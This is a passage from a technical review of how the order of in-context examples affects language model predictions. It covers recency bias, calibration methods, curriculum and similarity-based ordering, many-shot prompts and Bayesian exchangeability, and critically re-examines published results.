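When the examples were grouped by label, the models often favoured the last label, as recency bias predicts. With "ancient" and "modern" as the label words and all the "modern" examples last, all five models answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. When the labels alternated, three of the five answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. But in prompts of up to 16 examples, Llama 3 leaned towards "true" even when the "false" examples came last. The last label alone is therefore a poor predictor of the direction of the bias,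 which also depends on the rest of the sequence and the label words.

Three of Guo and Yuan's models are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. These models also showed order effects, so left-to-right processing cannot be the only cause.

Models can also counteract recency bias through some of their attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the prompt. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* identifies about two dozen heads that lower the score of the most recent label. Removing their contribution left the model biased towards that label. A weak recency bias in the output may therefore be the net result of two stronger effects that nearly cancel.

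### Contextual calibration step by step

Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, estimates the push from the prompt and removes it. It needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations.

1. Keep the prompt and its demonstrations exactly as they are, but replace the query with a text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probabilities of the labels, rescaled to add up to one. Call them $c_v$. An unbiased model would give every label the same probability.
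3. For each real query, divide the probability $p_v$ of each label by $c_v$.
4. Take the label with the largest result. To get probabilities again, divide each result by their sum:

$$q_v = \frac{p_v/c_v}{\sum_u p_u/c_u}.$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" when the query is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the query is a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333. Dividing each result by their sum, 2.190, gives corrected probabilities of 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from "positive" to "negative" because the model favored "positive" less strongly for the review than for a query with no content.

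With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. It subtracts the same amount from every query's log-odds.

The paper writes the correction in a different form. It multiplies the vector of label probabilities by a diagonal matrix with entries $1/c_v$, adds a vector of zeros, and takes the largest entry. Its general formula also applies a softmax, which exponentiates the entries before rescaling them and would give 0.38 and 0.62 in this example. The predicted label is the same either way, because both forms rank the labels in the same order.

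Zhao and colleagues averaged the label probabilities for three content-free inputs: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. The choice of input affects accuracy. With one SST-2 example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% after calibration with "the", and 79.4% after calibration with "the man."

These are some of their results with four in-context examples, as percentages with standard deviations in brackets. TREC involves sorting questions into six types, and LAMA is the fact-completion task.

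| Task | GPT-3 size | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) |
| SST-2 | 175B | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| AG News | 2.7B | 43.3 (8.3) | 71.1 (8.5) |
| AG News | 175B | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| TREC | 2.7B | 25.8 (11.5) | 38.6 (13.2) |
| LAMA | 175B | 62.0 (2.4) | 61.8 (2.9) |

The gains from calibration were large where the model was doing badly and close to zero where it was already doing well or where the answer could be almost any word. Calibration also reduced the variation between prompts in most cases, though not for the small model on AG News and TREC. But the standard deviations come from five different sets of examples, each in one arbitrary order and often with unequal numbers of each label, so they don't separately measure how much calibration reduces order sensitivity.

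### What a shifted threshold can repair

Contextual calibration can correct a misplaced threshold, but it shifts the scores of any two reviews by the same amount, so it cannot change which one the model scores as more positive. If the model has inferred the wrong task from the demonstrations, its scores may no longer separate positive reviews from negative ones, and moving the threshold will not fix that.

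Liu's prompts with a single repeated label produced both kinds of failure in Pythia-1B. Accuracy was 0% on three tasks before calibration. After calibration, it was 100% on arithmetic, 60% on sorting descriptions of cats and dogs, and still 0% on negation. The same uncalibrated score can therefore have different causes, which an evaluator can't tell apart from that score alone.

Open-ended answers, such as a written solution to a maths problem, are even harder to calibrate because they have no short list of labels whose probabilities can be corrected. For text-generation tasks, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token. This was enough because the model's predictions were nearly fixed after that, but it would not be enough for a long explanation. Guo and Yuan applied the correction at every step as their diffusion models filled in an answer, and this repaired only 4 of 96 test conditions,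 even though the answers were single label words.

The estimate also applies to only one prompt, so a new order or a new set of examples needs a new "N/A" run. This adds little computation if an evaluation uses one fixed prompt, but many systems retrieve different examples for every query. With three empty inputs, each query then takes four runs of the model instead of one. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this extra computation as its reason for seeking a more efficient estimate of the bias.

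### Later corrections

Most later methods still subtract a reference value but change where it comes from. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports results for an early successor. With four examples, the open model Bloom averaged 71.7% accuracy without correction, 75.9% with contextual calibration and 78.5% with the new method.

Batch calibration's reference value is the model's average log-probability for each label over a batch of real test questions. The method subtracts this average from each question's own log-probability for that label. Suppose four reviews have log-odds of 1.2, 1.8, 2.9 and 3.3 in favour of "positive", so the model labels all four positive. Subtracting their mean of 2.3 leaves −1.1, −0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, which changes the first two labels to negative.

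Guo and Yuan compared several corrections on their five models with eight examples in the prompt. In 45 of the 86 conditions they tested, the model had collapsed, meaning it gave one label to at least 80% of the queries and its accuracy was near chance. The table shows in how many of these 45 conditions each method restored a reasonable balance between the labels.

| Method | Source of the reference value | Rebalanced, of 45 |
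| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual calibration | Same prompt with an empty query | 16 |
| Domain-context calibration | Same prompt with random words from the task's texts | 16 |
| PMI (pointwise mutual information) | Same query without demonstrations | 4 |
| Batch calibration | Mean over the test questions | 45 |

Subtracting the mean almost guarantees a rough balance, so achieving it in all 45 conditions is weaker evidence than it seems. The recovery of accuracy in 36 of those conditions is better evidence, because it means the model was already separating the queries correctly before the subtraction. In the other nine, the scores contained no usable information about the query after the mean was subtracted.

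Contextual calibration probably failed so often because "N/A" revealed only part of the model's bias. Guo and Yuan measured the bias on empty queries as a share of the average bias on real ones. In the 38 most severe cases, contextual calibration never worked when that share was below 0.55. It could also stop working as the prompt grew. In one diffusion model it worked with up to 16 examples, but by 24 the model was again answering "positive" every time.

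A weakness of batch calibration is that the mean reflects the questions' true labels as well as the model's bias. If 90% of the test reviews are negative, the mean will be low even for an unbiased model, and subtracting it will turn some correct negative answers into positive ones. Guo and Yuan's test sets were balanced, so this problem could not appear. The method also needs a batch of questions before it can correct any of them, so Guo and Yuan treat it as a way to locate the bias, not as a fix for systems in use.

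Other comparisons also favour newer methods over contextual calibration, but no single method is always best. *RBCorr* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning. Its own correction generally gave the largest accuracy gains on questions with two or three choices, and batch calibration did best on questions with four. Both methods generally beat contextual calibration.

Labels of several words bring a further problem, because each additional token lowers a label's total probability. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a correction for length and reports the best results on datasets with many such labels, such as lists of banking queries. The same method repaired none of the 15 collapsed conditions on which Guo and Yuan tried it. Their labels were single words, some of which split into two tokens, so label length probably did not cause the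 collapse.

### Averaging over several orders

An evaluator can also run the same query under several orders and average the label probabilities. If three orders give "positive" 0.62, 0.55 and 0.44, the average is 0.54. This leaves in place any bias that all the orders share, but it reduces the part that varies between them. (Lu and colleagues instead used entropy to choose among orders, as the section on capability elicitation describes.)

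Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tested averaging with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions made from GSM8K. One of their measures was expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

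$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.50 and gets 45% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The GSM8K results also include log loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Lower is better for both log loss and calibration error.

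| Orders averaged | Accuracy | Log loss | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.432 | 1.542 | 0.3204 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 1.516 | 0.3159 |
| 4 | 0.430 | 1.502 | 0.3096 |
| 8 | 0.429 | 1.495 | 0.3097 |

Calibration error fell by about one percentage point, all within the first four orders, and accuracy stayed near 0.43. The improvement in log loss is equivalent to raising the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right answer from 21.4% to 22.4%.

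Averaging over eight orders left the model badly overconfident. If its confidence was too high in every bin, an accuracy of 0.43 and a calibration error of 0.32 imply an average confidence of about 0.75, which averaging reduced to about 0.74. If each question had four options, assigning 25% to each would have given a log loss of 1.386, lower than the model's loss even after averaging.

Part of the gain from averaging predictions over orders is automatic. The highest probability in an average of several distributions can't exceed the average of their highest probabilities, so averaging can lower a model's mean confidence but never raise it. This helps an overconfident model but could make an underconfident one worse. The guarantee is firmer for log loss, since the averaged prediction's loss is never higher than the average loss across the sampled orders (see the section on theory).

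### Better probabilities and better answers

A model can have a low calibration error and still get most answers wrong. One that guesses among four options and gives each of them 25% has a calibration error of zero and an accuracy of 25%. Zhao and colleagues explicitly distinguish contextual calibration from calibration in the statistical sense, which means matching confidence to accuracy. They compare their method to zeroing a weighing scale before use. Their evidence is about accuracy and doesn't show that the corrected probabilities are reliable measures of confidence.

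Correcting probabilities improves answers when many of the errors are biased towards the same label. If an order makes "negative" too likely for every review, a single shift in the probabilities can correct many wrong answers, as it did for the small GPT-3 on SST-2. Averaging over orders can also reduce this bias if some orders make one label too likely and others make it too unlikely.

Averaging predictions over orders helps much less when the model gives the wrong answer in nearly every order. Chlon and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 MMLU questions with eight demonstrations in 16 random orders. Averaging lowered the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212, a small but statistically clear gain. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could be due to chance. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of those the model was wrong in all 16 orders. Picking the best order for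 each of the other 40 would have raised accuracy by only another 3.3 percentage points.

Averaging will therefore often show no benefit in an evaluation that records only the most probable answer. The benefit matters more when a decision depends on the probability itself, for example when a system sends every answer below 90% confidence to a person to check. In that case, a model that is right 43% of the time but about 74% confident on average is still a poor guide, whatever the order of its examples.

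## Curriculum order and prompts with many examples

Trying random orders shows how much accuracy can vary, but an evaluator would rather have a rule for choosing a good order without testing many first. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) lists two common rules. One puts easy examples before hard ones, and the other puts the example most similar to the query last, next to the query. Both have some positive results, mostly small, but neither has worked consistently across tasks and models.

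### Easy examples first

Curriculum learning started as a training method, in which a network gets easy data first and harder data later. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Learn Step by Step*, applied the idea to prompts. Five people, from undergraduates to professors, ranked a set of demonstrations by difficulty, and their average ranking set the order. The tasks all used scientific papers: classifying citations, judging how two sentences relate, and extracting information. The baseline used expert-chosen examples in random order. These are the average F1 scores:

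| Model | Random order | Easy to hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 41.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 46.6 | 50.3 |

All nine combinations of model and task improved, by 0.3 to 12.7 points. The largest gain, Mixtral's on the sentence-pair task, is hard to interpret. With random order, Mixtral scored 37.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 over three random seeds. If the seeds had produced three different fixed orders, it would be odd for those three to score almost the same and for a fourth to score 12.7 points higher. Perhaps each test question got its own random order, which would average out the effects of individual orders. In that case, the experiment compared one fixed order with an average over many, and a fixed order can beat the average for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

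A second version of the method gives better evidence, because its order differs from query to query. It takes the five examples most similar to the query and sorts them from lowest to highest perplexity, which here is one divided by the probability the model gives the example's correct label. An example with a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, so it goes before one with a probability of 0.25 and a perplexity of 4. For Mixtral and Llama 2, this beat a random order of the same five examples on every task, by 0.5 to 3.1 points.

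Models without instruction tuning did 7.16% worse on average with easy-to-hard order. Liu, Liu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning gives models the ability to follow a curriculum. That may be so, but some models would also gain and others lose if the order had no general effect.

Ma, Jiang and Huang (2025), in *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning*, ran a cleaner test, using Llama 3 8B on three maths datasets and two commonsense ones. A fine-tuned model first broke every question into a series of operations, such as "select" and "group". An example qualified for a query's prompt if its operations matched the first few operations of the query, and its difficulty was the number of operations. Ma and colleagues then picked from the qualifying examples in four ways and compared easy-to-hard with random order for each:

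| Which examples | Random order | Easy to hard | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The easiest | 70.55 | 70.79 | +0.24 |
| The hardest | 70.29 | 69.77 | −0.52 |
| A random choice | 71.17 | 71.70 | +0.53 |
| At most one per difficulty level | 70.11 | 72.37 | +2.26 |

Only the last row shows much of an effect. This is partly expected, since sorting by difficulty can't do much when the examples are about equally hard. But randomly chosen examples also vary in difficulty, and the gain for them was half a point.

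The 2.26 points also depend heavily on the two smallest test sets. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on StrategyQA and 4.7 on AQuA, which is 13 questions out of 229 and 12 out of 254, and it fell by a point on the 1,211 questions of CommonsenseQA. Pooled over all 4,013 questions, the gain is 1.4 points. (The published average for random order in that row also looks slightly off. The five dataset scores average 69.72, which would make the unweighted gain 2.7.)

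A control for easy-to-hard ordering is to run the same examples from hard to easy. *DSMentor* (2025) does this with data-science agents that work through a series of tasks and reuse earlier ones as examples. Both directions beat a random order. Easy-to-hard often did better than hard-to-easy, though hard-to-easy was 0.4% ahead on one benchmark. If both directions help, part of the benefit must come from something they share, such as placing tasks of similar difficulty next to each other.

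The broadest test of easy-to-hard order found almost no benefit. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. Most prompts had 64 examples, and a model rated their difficulty. Easy-to-hard order was significantly better than random selection in 3 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, and chance alone would produce two or three at the 95% threshold used. The paper also tested the method of Liu, Liu and colleagues, which scored 0.543 on classification against 0.539 for random selection, and 0.307 on summarisation against 0.311. All the differences were within the variation between runs.

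This isn't a strict replication, because the prompts were much longer and the tasks and models were different. Easy-to-hard order could still matter with five examples and stop mattering with 64. But the analogy with teaching has also weakened for training, where it applies more directly. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports no consistent advantage from training models on easy deduction problems first, in either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

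### The most similar example last

The second rule came from work on choosing examples. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, used a sentence encoder to turn each training question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They gave GPT-3 the 64 training questions nearest to each query. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, this raised the share of exactly correct answers from 28.6% to 41.6%.

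The order of those 64 examples mattered far less. Nearest-first order scored 41.6%, nearest-last scored 42.8%, and three random orders scored 42.0%, 42.5% and 42.0%. On two other question sets, nearest-first was slightly better. Liu, Shen and colleagues concluded that the best order depends on the data. According to the survey, this work places the closest example last, but the default in the 2021 paper put it first.

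A fuller comparison comes from *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (2023), which used OpenAI's Codex with four examples to summarise code, fix bugs and write short programs. It crossed three ways of choosing the examples with three orders and scored the results on nine measures. Nearest-last was best in 17 of the 27 comparisons, counting one tie, where chance would give about nine. The measures overlap a lot, so this is less impressive than it sounds, and the margins were small. For retrieved examples, these were the percentages of outputs that exactly matched the reference:

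| Order | Bug fixing | Program writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 30.45 | 18.53 |
| Nearest last | 30.95 | 17.60 |
| Nearest first | 29.80 | 18.20 |

Retrieving similar examples, by contrast, raised the bug-fixing score from 9.52 to 30.45.

Other results are mixed. In experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, nearest-last beat a random order in three of six comparisons, by at most half a point, and lost the other three, once by 3.8 points. *Improving In-Context Learning with Prediction Feedback for Sentiment Analysis* (2024) found that order hardly mattered for restaurant reviews, while nearest-first was generally better on a set of tweets. Some methods rank examples by estimated usefulness instead of similarity. Among these, *D.Va* (2025) reports the best results with the less informative examples first, but in *Learning to Select In-Context Demonstration Preferred by Large Language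 Model* (2025), ranking from least to most useful or the reverse changed results by half a point or less.

Recency bias may explain why nearest-last ordering helps where it does. The training example most similar to a query often has the same answer as the query, so a model that tends to repeat the last answer will be right more often if that example comes last. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, isolates this effect on 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the query. Accuracy was up to 71 percentage points higher when such an example came last than when it came earlier, and up to 47 points lower when it came first. These figures are imprecise because there were so few problems. If nearest-last ordering does work this way, it would lower accuracy on queries whose nearest neighbour has a different answer.

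With many examples, even the small differences disappear. Baek and colleagues compared the three orders on all four of their types of task (scores from 0 to 1, with standard deviations over repeated runs in brackets):

| Order | Summarisation | Translation | Reasoning | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.310 (0.004) | 0.553 (0.004) | 0.650 (0.023) | 0.539 (0.007) |
| Nearest first | 0.307 (0.006) | 0.557 (0.004) | 0.641 (0.027) | 0.534 (0.010) |
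| Nearest last | 0.309 (0.003) | 0.552 (0.007) | 0.648 (0.021) | 0.539 (0.005) |

The reasoning scores varied by two to three points between runs, so an order effect of a point or so could be hidden there.

### A thousand labelled examples

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured how order sensitivity changes as a prompt grows. They tested versions of Llama 2 7B adapted to long prompts, along with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. They reshuffled the examples three times and counted how many answers to 250 test questions changed. On every dataset, reshuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as reshuffling ten.

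Part of this drop probably comes from the models getting better at the tasks. Ten examples can illustrate at most ten of 151 labels, so a model has to guess at the rest, and those guesses change easily. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of one Llama 2 version by an average of 36.8 points, which probably left fewer borderline answers that a new order could change.

Order can still matter in a long prompt. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted the examples by label, accuracy on the 151-label dataset fell by 25.7 points with 1,169 examples, though sorting had made little difference in short prompts. Random shuffles would be very unlikely to reveal this drop, because practically every shuffle of a thousand examples mixes the labels well. The spread in accuracy over random orders therefore measures only how much well-mixed orders differ from each other. An evaluator who uses a dataset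 file sorted by label could get a much lower score than with any of the shuffles.

A further experiment suggests why sorting does harm. Bertsch and colleagues altered the model's attention so that each example could attend only to a block of nearby examples and to the first few in the prompt, while the query could still attend to all of them. On a dataset of banking requests with 77 labels, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of normal accuracy, but with blocks of fewer than ten, accuracy was close to zero. The model seems to need a few contrasting examples nearby to represent each example well, after which the query mostly retrieves the relevant ones. Sorting by label removes the nearby contrast, whereas reshuffling keeps it and changes only where the relevant examples appear in the prompt.

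Grouping related examples can also help. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a text version of a psychology experiment in which the right answers follow a rule with several parts. Both models did better when related trials came in blocks than when they alternated.

### Examples with written-out solutions

In October 2026, *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* repeated the claim that many examples can make a model more robust to their order, without limiting it to classification. Chung, Liu and colleagues had already reported the opposite for reasoning tasks in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (May 2026). Each of their examples consisted of a question, a solution written out step by step (a chain of thought, or CoT) and the final answer. The tasks were school competition maths, grouped by subject,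 and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels.

They put one set of examples into five random orders and took the standard deviation of the five accuracies. As the number of examples increased, the standard deviation stayed low on classification tasks but grew on reasoning tasks, up to the maximum of 128 examples. This held for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. With eight examples, Li and colleagues had found that order affected maths word problems less than news topic classification, so longer prompts may reverse that ranking.

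But the growth is less regular than this summary implies. Chung and colleagues repeated the measurement on a new sample of examples. These are the standard deviations over five orders, in percentage points, with the solutions that came with the dataset:

| Model and subject | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 (geometry: 90) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
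| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

The spread ends higher than it began in three of the four rows. The paper gives six more series for prompts with solutions written by language models, and the spread rose in two of them and fell in four.

A standard deviation from five orders is a very rough estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, two such estimates have to differ by a factor of about 3.1 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only two of the ten series changed that much between the shortest and the longest prompt, one rising from 0.61 to 2.01 and the other falling from 2.05 to 0.52. Random decoding also adds some spread, because Chung and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings, which involve some randomness for Qwen3's reasoning mode.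 The number theory scores are consistent with a test set of 540 questions. With that many questions, a standard deviation of 0.8 points arises if 7% of them change between right and wrong from one run to the next.

The order effect is clearest in the Llama row, and it depended on where the solutions came from. When the prompt contained solutions that Llama itself had generated, its standard deviation with 32 examples fell from 8.1 points to 1.1 and its accuracy rose from 22% to 36%, even though all of those solutions had wrong final answers. Some of the sensitivity to order thus seems to arise when a model can't make much use of the examples.

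### The turning-angle account

According to Chung and colleagues, a model can classify a query by finding similar examples and reusing their labels, but a similar maths question may need a different method. One of their queries asks for a length in a right triangle divided by an altitude. A very similar example, also about right triangles, uses the fixed side ratios of a 30-60-90 triangle, which don't help. In line with this, choosing the most similar examples improved accuracy on banking requests but lowered it on the reasoning tasks, where even the least similar examples did better. Chung and colleagues conclude that the model must be learning a procedure from the sequence as it reads, and that a learner does better when each step follows smoothly from the last.

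To measure smoothness, they embed each example, including its solution, as a point $\mathbf{e}_i$. An order of the examples is then a path through these points. Write $\mathbf{v}_i=\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{e}_{i-1}$ for the step that arrives at example $i$. The turning angle there is the angle between that step and the next one:

$$\theta_i=\arccos\frac{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_{i+1}}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_{i+1}\|}.$$

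In two dimensions, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0) is straight, so its angle is 0°. The angle is 90° if the last point is (1, 1) instead, and 180° if the path returns to (0, 0). The total for an order is the sum of its angles, and a lower total means a smoother path.

Over random orders of 128 examples, total angle and accuracy had a correlation of −0.547, so smoother orders (those with a smaller total angle) tended to score higher. The angle accounted for about 30% of the variation in accuracy. By subject, the correlations were −0.545 for geometry, −0.468 for number theory and −0.628 for counting and probability.

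These correlations come from the same five random orders as the standard deviations. With five points, a correlation at least as strong as −0.547, positive or negative, occurs by chance about one time in three. Scores from several models would add points, but these would still come from the same five orders. The agreement between the three subjects makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

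There is also a problem with using random orders at all. Suppose the embeddings are roughly independent draws in a space of many dimensions, and let $T$ be their total variance. Two successive steps share the point $\mathbf{e}_i$ with opposite signs, so on average

$$\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_{i+1}\approx -T,\qquad \|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2\approx 2T,\qquad \cos\theta_i\approx-\tfrac12,$$

and the typical angle is 120°. Practically every random order is a jagged path, and all of them are about equally jagged. The average angle also varies less between orders as the prompt gets longer, roughly three times less with 128 examples than with 16.

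This makes it harder to accept the paper's explanation for the growing spread, which is that longer random sequences are more likely to contain sharp jumps. All random sequences tend to contain more jumps as they get longer, so this doesn't by itself explain why accuracy would vary more between them. The explanation could still work if accuracy depends on the total angle, which varies more in longer prompts. But the smoothness score that Chung and colleagues correlate with accuracy uses the average angle.

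### Building a smooth order

The better evidence comes from orders that Chung and colleagues constructed on purpose. Checking every permutation for the lowest total angle is impossible with 128 examples, so their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a good approximation:

1. Embed every example, with its solution and answer.
2. Give each ordered pair of examples a cost, the sum of two terms. The first is the distance between them, divided by the largest distance in the set.
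3. For the second term, find the example nearest to the midpoint of the pair. Take the angle between the step from the first example to the second and the step from the second to this midpoint example, and divide it by 180°.
4. Search for a short round trip through all the examples, as in the travelling salesman problem. Start by always moving to the cheapest unvisited example, then improve the route by reversing stretches of it.
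5. Cut the round trip at its longest link. Repeat from up to ten starting points and keep the path with the smallest average turning angle.

This takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. The table gives accuracy before and after reordering, where "before" means the examples' original order:

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.63 → 89.26 | 91.11 → 92.59 | 88.56 → 92.04 | 91.48 → 91.85 |
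| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.67 → 85.56 | 87.96 → 87.85 | 86.30 → 87.78 | 90.93 → 90.74 |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 75.99 → 81.21 | 74.74 → 78.08 | 75.37 → 80.79 | 75.78 → 75.99 |
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.18 → 65.55 | 65.76 → 68.27 | 65.14 → 68.89 | 73.07 → 73.90 |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.52 → 80.52 | 82.47 → 83.12 | 83.77 → 85.06 | 85.71 → 88.31 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 75.97 → 76.62 | 74.03 → 75.32 | 70.78 → 73.38 | 72.73 → 75.32 |

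The 5.42-point gain in the paper's abstract is for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples, where the score rose from 75.37 to 80.79. These scores are consistent with a test set of 479 questions, which would mean 26 more correct answers. Of the 24 comparisons, 18 show a gain, five show a loss and one shows no change. The average gain is 1.6 points, although the paper's introduction gives an average of 3.81%. A second embedding model produced a similar average, again with 18 gains.

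A good order helped most with 64 examples. The average gain rose from 0.6 points with 16 examples to 1.5 with 32 and 3.0 with 64, then fell to 1.1 with 128, which doesn't fit the idea that order matters more in longer prompts. GPT-5.2's best geometry score, 81.21, came from a smooth order of 16 examples, and its score fell to 75.99 with a smooth order of 128.

Each comparison also uses a single order as its baseline. Comparing the method's order and the original order with, say, 50 random orders of the same examples would help show whether the method finds unusually good orders or the original was a poor one.

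### Smoothness, grouping and learning

A smooth path tends to keep similar examples together, so the gains might come from grouping by topic rather than from turning angles. Chung and colleagues built a control that uses the same examples and distance term but inverts the angle term, so the path still tends to connect nearby examples but turns sharply between them. They ran it on number theory and geometry with both models and all four prompt lengths.

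The smooth order beat the sharp-turning order in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. This is the paper's strongest result, and chance is not a plausible explanation. On number theory, however, the smooth order averaged 0.2 points below the original order and the sharp-turning control averaged 3.0 points below it, so the gap came from making the control worse. On geometry, the smooth order did improve on the original in most cases. The gap between the two constructed orders shrank as the prompt grew, from 4.1 points with 16 examples to 1.8 with 128, which again is the opposite of what one would expect if longer prompts were more sensitive to order.

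The control may not completely separate angle from grouping. A turning angle depends on three successive examples, but the search can only score pairs, so the method substitutes the example near the midpoint for the one that comes next. The control therefore forces sharp turns only to the extent that this approximation is accurate. Inverting the angle term also changes how much the distance term influences the route, so neighbours in the sharp-turning order may be farther apart than neighbours in the smooth one. Running the search with the distance term alone would show how much grouping achieves by itself.

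It is also unclear how much "learning" adds to the claim that the model responds to order. Recency bias makes order matter too, and nobody would call that learning from a curriculum. Chung and colleagues do offer one direct test. They kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first example's solution, so that nearly all of them no longer fitted their questions. If the model learns procedures from the solutions, this should hurt:

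| Geometry accuracy | 16 examples | 128 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, real solutions | 57.62 | 67.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, copied solution | 57.62 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, real solutions | 66.17 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3-14B, copied solution | 67.01 | 70.56 |

With 128 examples, the copied solution did lower scores, by 1.3 and 2.5 points, or 6 and 12 questions, so the solutions probably do contribute something. But with the copied solution, Qwen3-8B still got 87% of the improvement it got from 112 more real examples, and Qwen3-14B got about half. Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement must come from the questions and answers, or just from the longer prompt.

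The paper compares a good prompt to a textbook that leads from basic to advanced material. Total turning angle can't capture that progression, because it is the same for a sequence and its reverse. An order that builds from simple angle-chasing to hard geometry proofs gets the same score as one that starts with the proofs and works down. Running the smooth orders backwards would be an easy way to test whether direction matters. If accuracy stays the same, as *DSMentor*'s results in both directions suggest it might, then the model benefits from having related examples next to each other, and the textbook comparison is misleading.

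## Theory and tests inside the model: why order changes the prediction

One way to explain order sensitivity is to start from a learner that has none. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability $\theta$ of landing heads, and every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before the first toss (a uniform prior). After each toss, a Bayesian learner multiplies this prior by the probability of what happened, which is $\theta$ for heads and $1-\theta$ for tails. Three heads and one tail give $\theta^3(1-\theta)$ whichever toss was the tail, because the order of a multiplication doesn't matter. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is the average of $\theta$ after this update:

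$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\cdot\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The learner also gives every order of these four tosses the same probability. If the tail comes last, the learner's successive predictions multiply to 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If the tail comes first, they multiply to 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 3/5, which is also 1/20.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

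Observations are exchangeable if they have the same probability in whatever order they arrive. For every number of observations $n$ and every permutation $\sigma$,

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n)=P(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n)}).$$

Any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden parameter, like the coin's $\theta$, and then drawn each observation independently given that parameter. This result is de Finetti's theorem, which *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) applies to transformers. Because of the theorem, *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) treats exchangeability as the property that lets a next-item predictor do Bayesian inference.

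The theorem connects order sensitivity to a popular theory of in-context learning, in which the model infers a hidden task from the demonstrations and then makes a Bayesian prediction for the query. When the order of the examples carries no information, an exact Bayesian prediction cannot depend on it, so a model whose probabilities change with their order can at best approximate Bayesian prediction.

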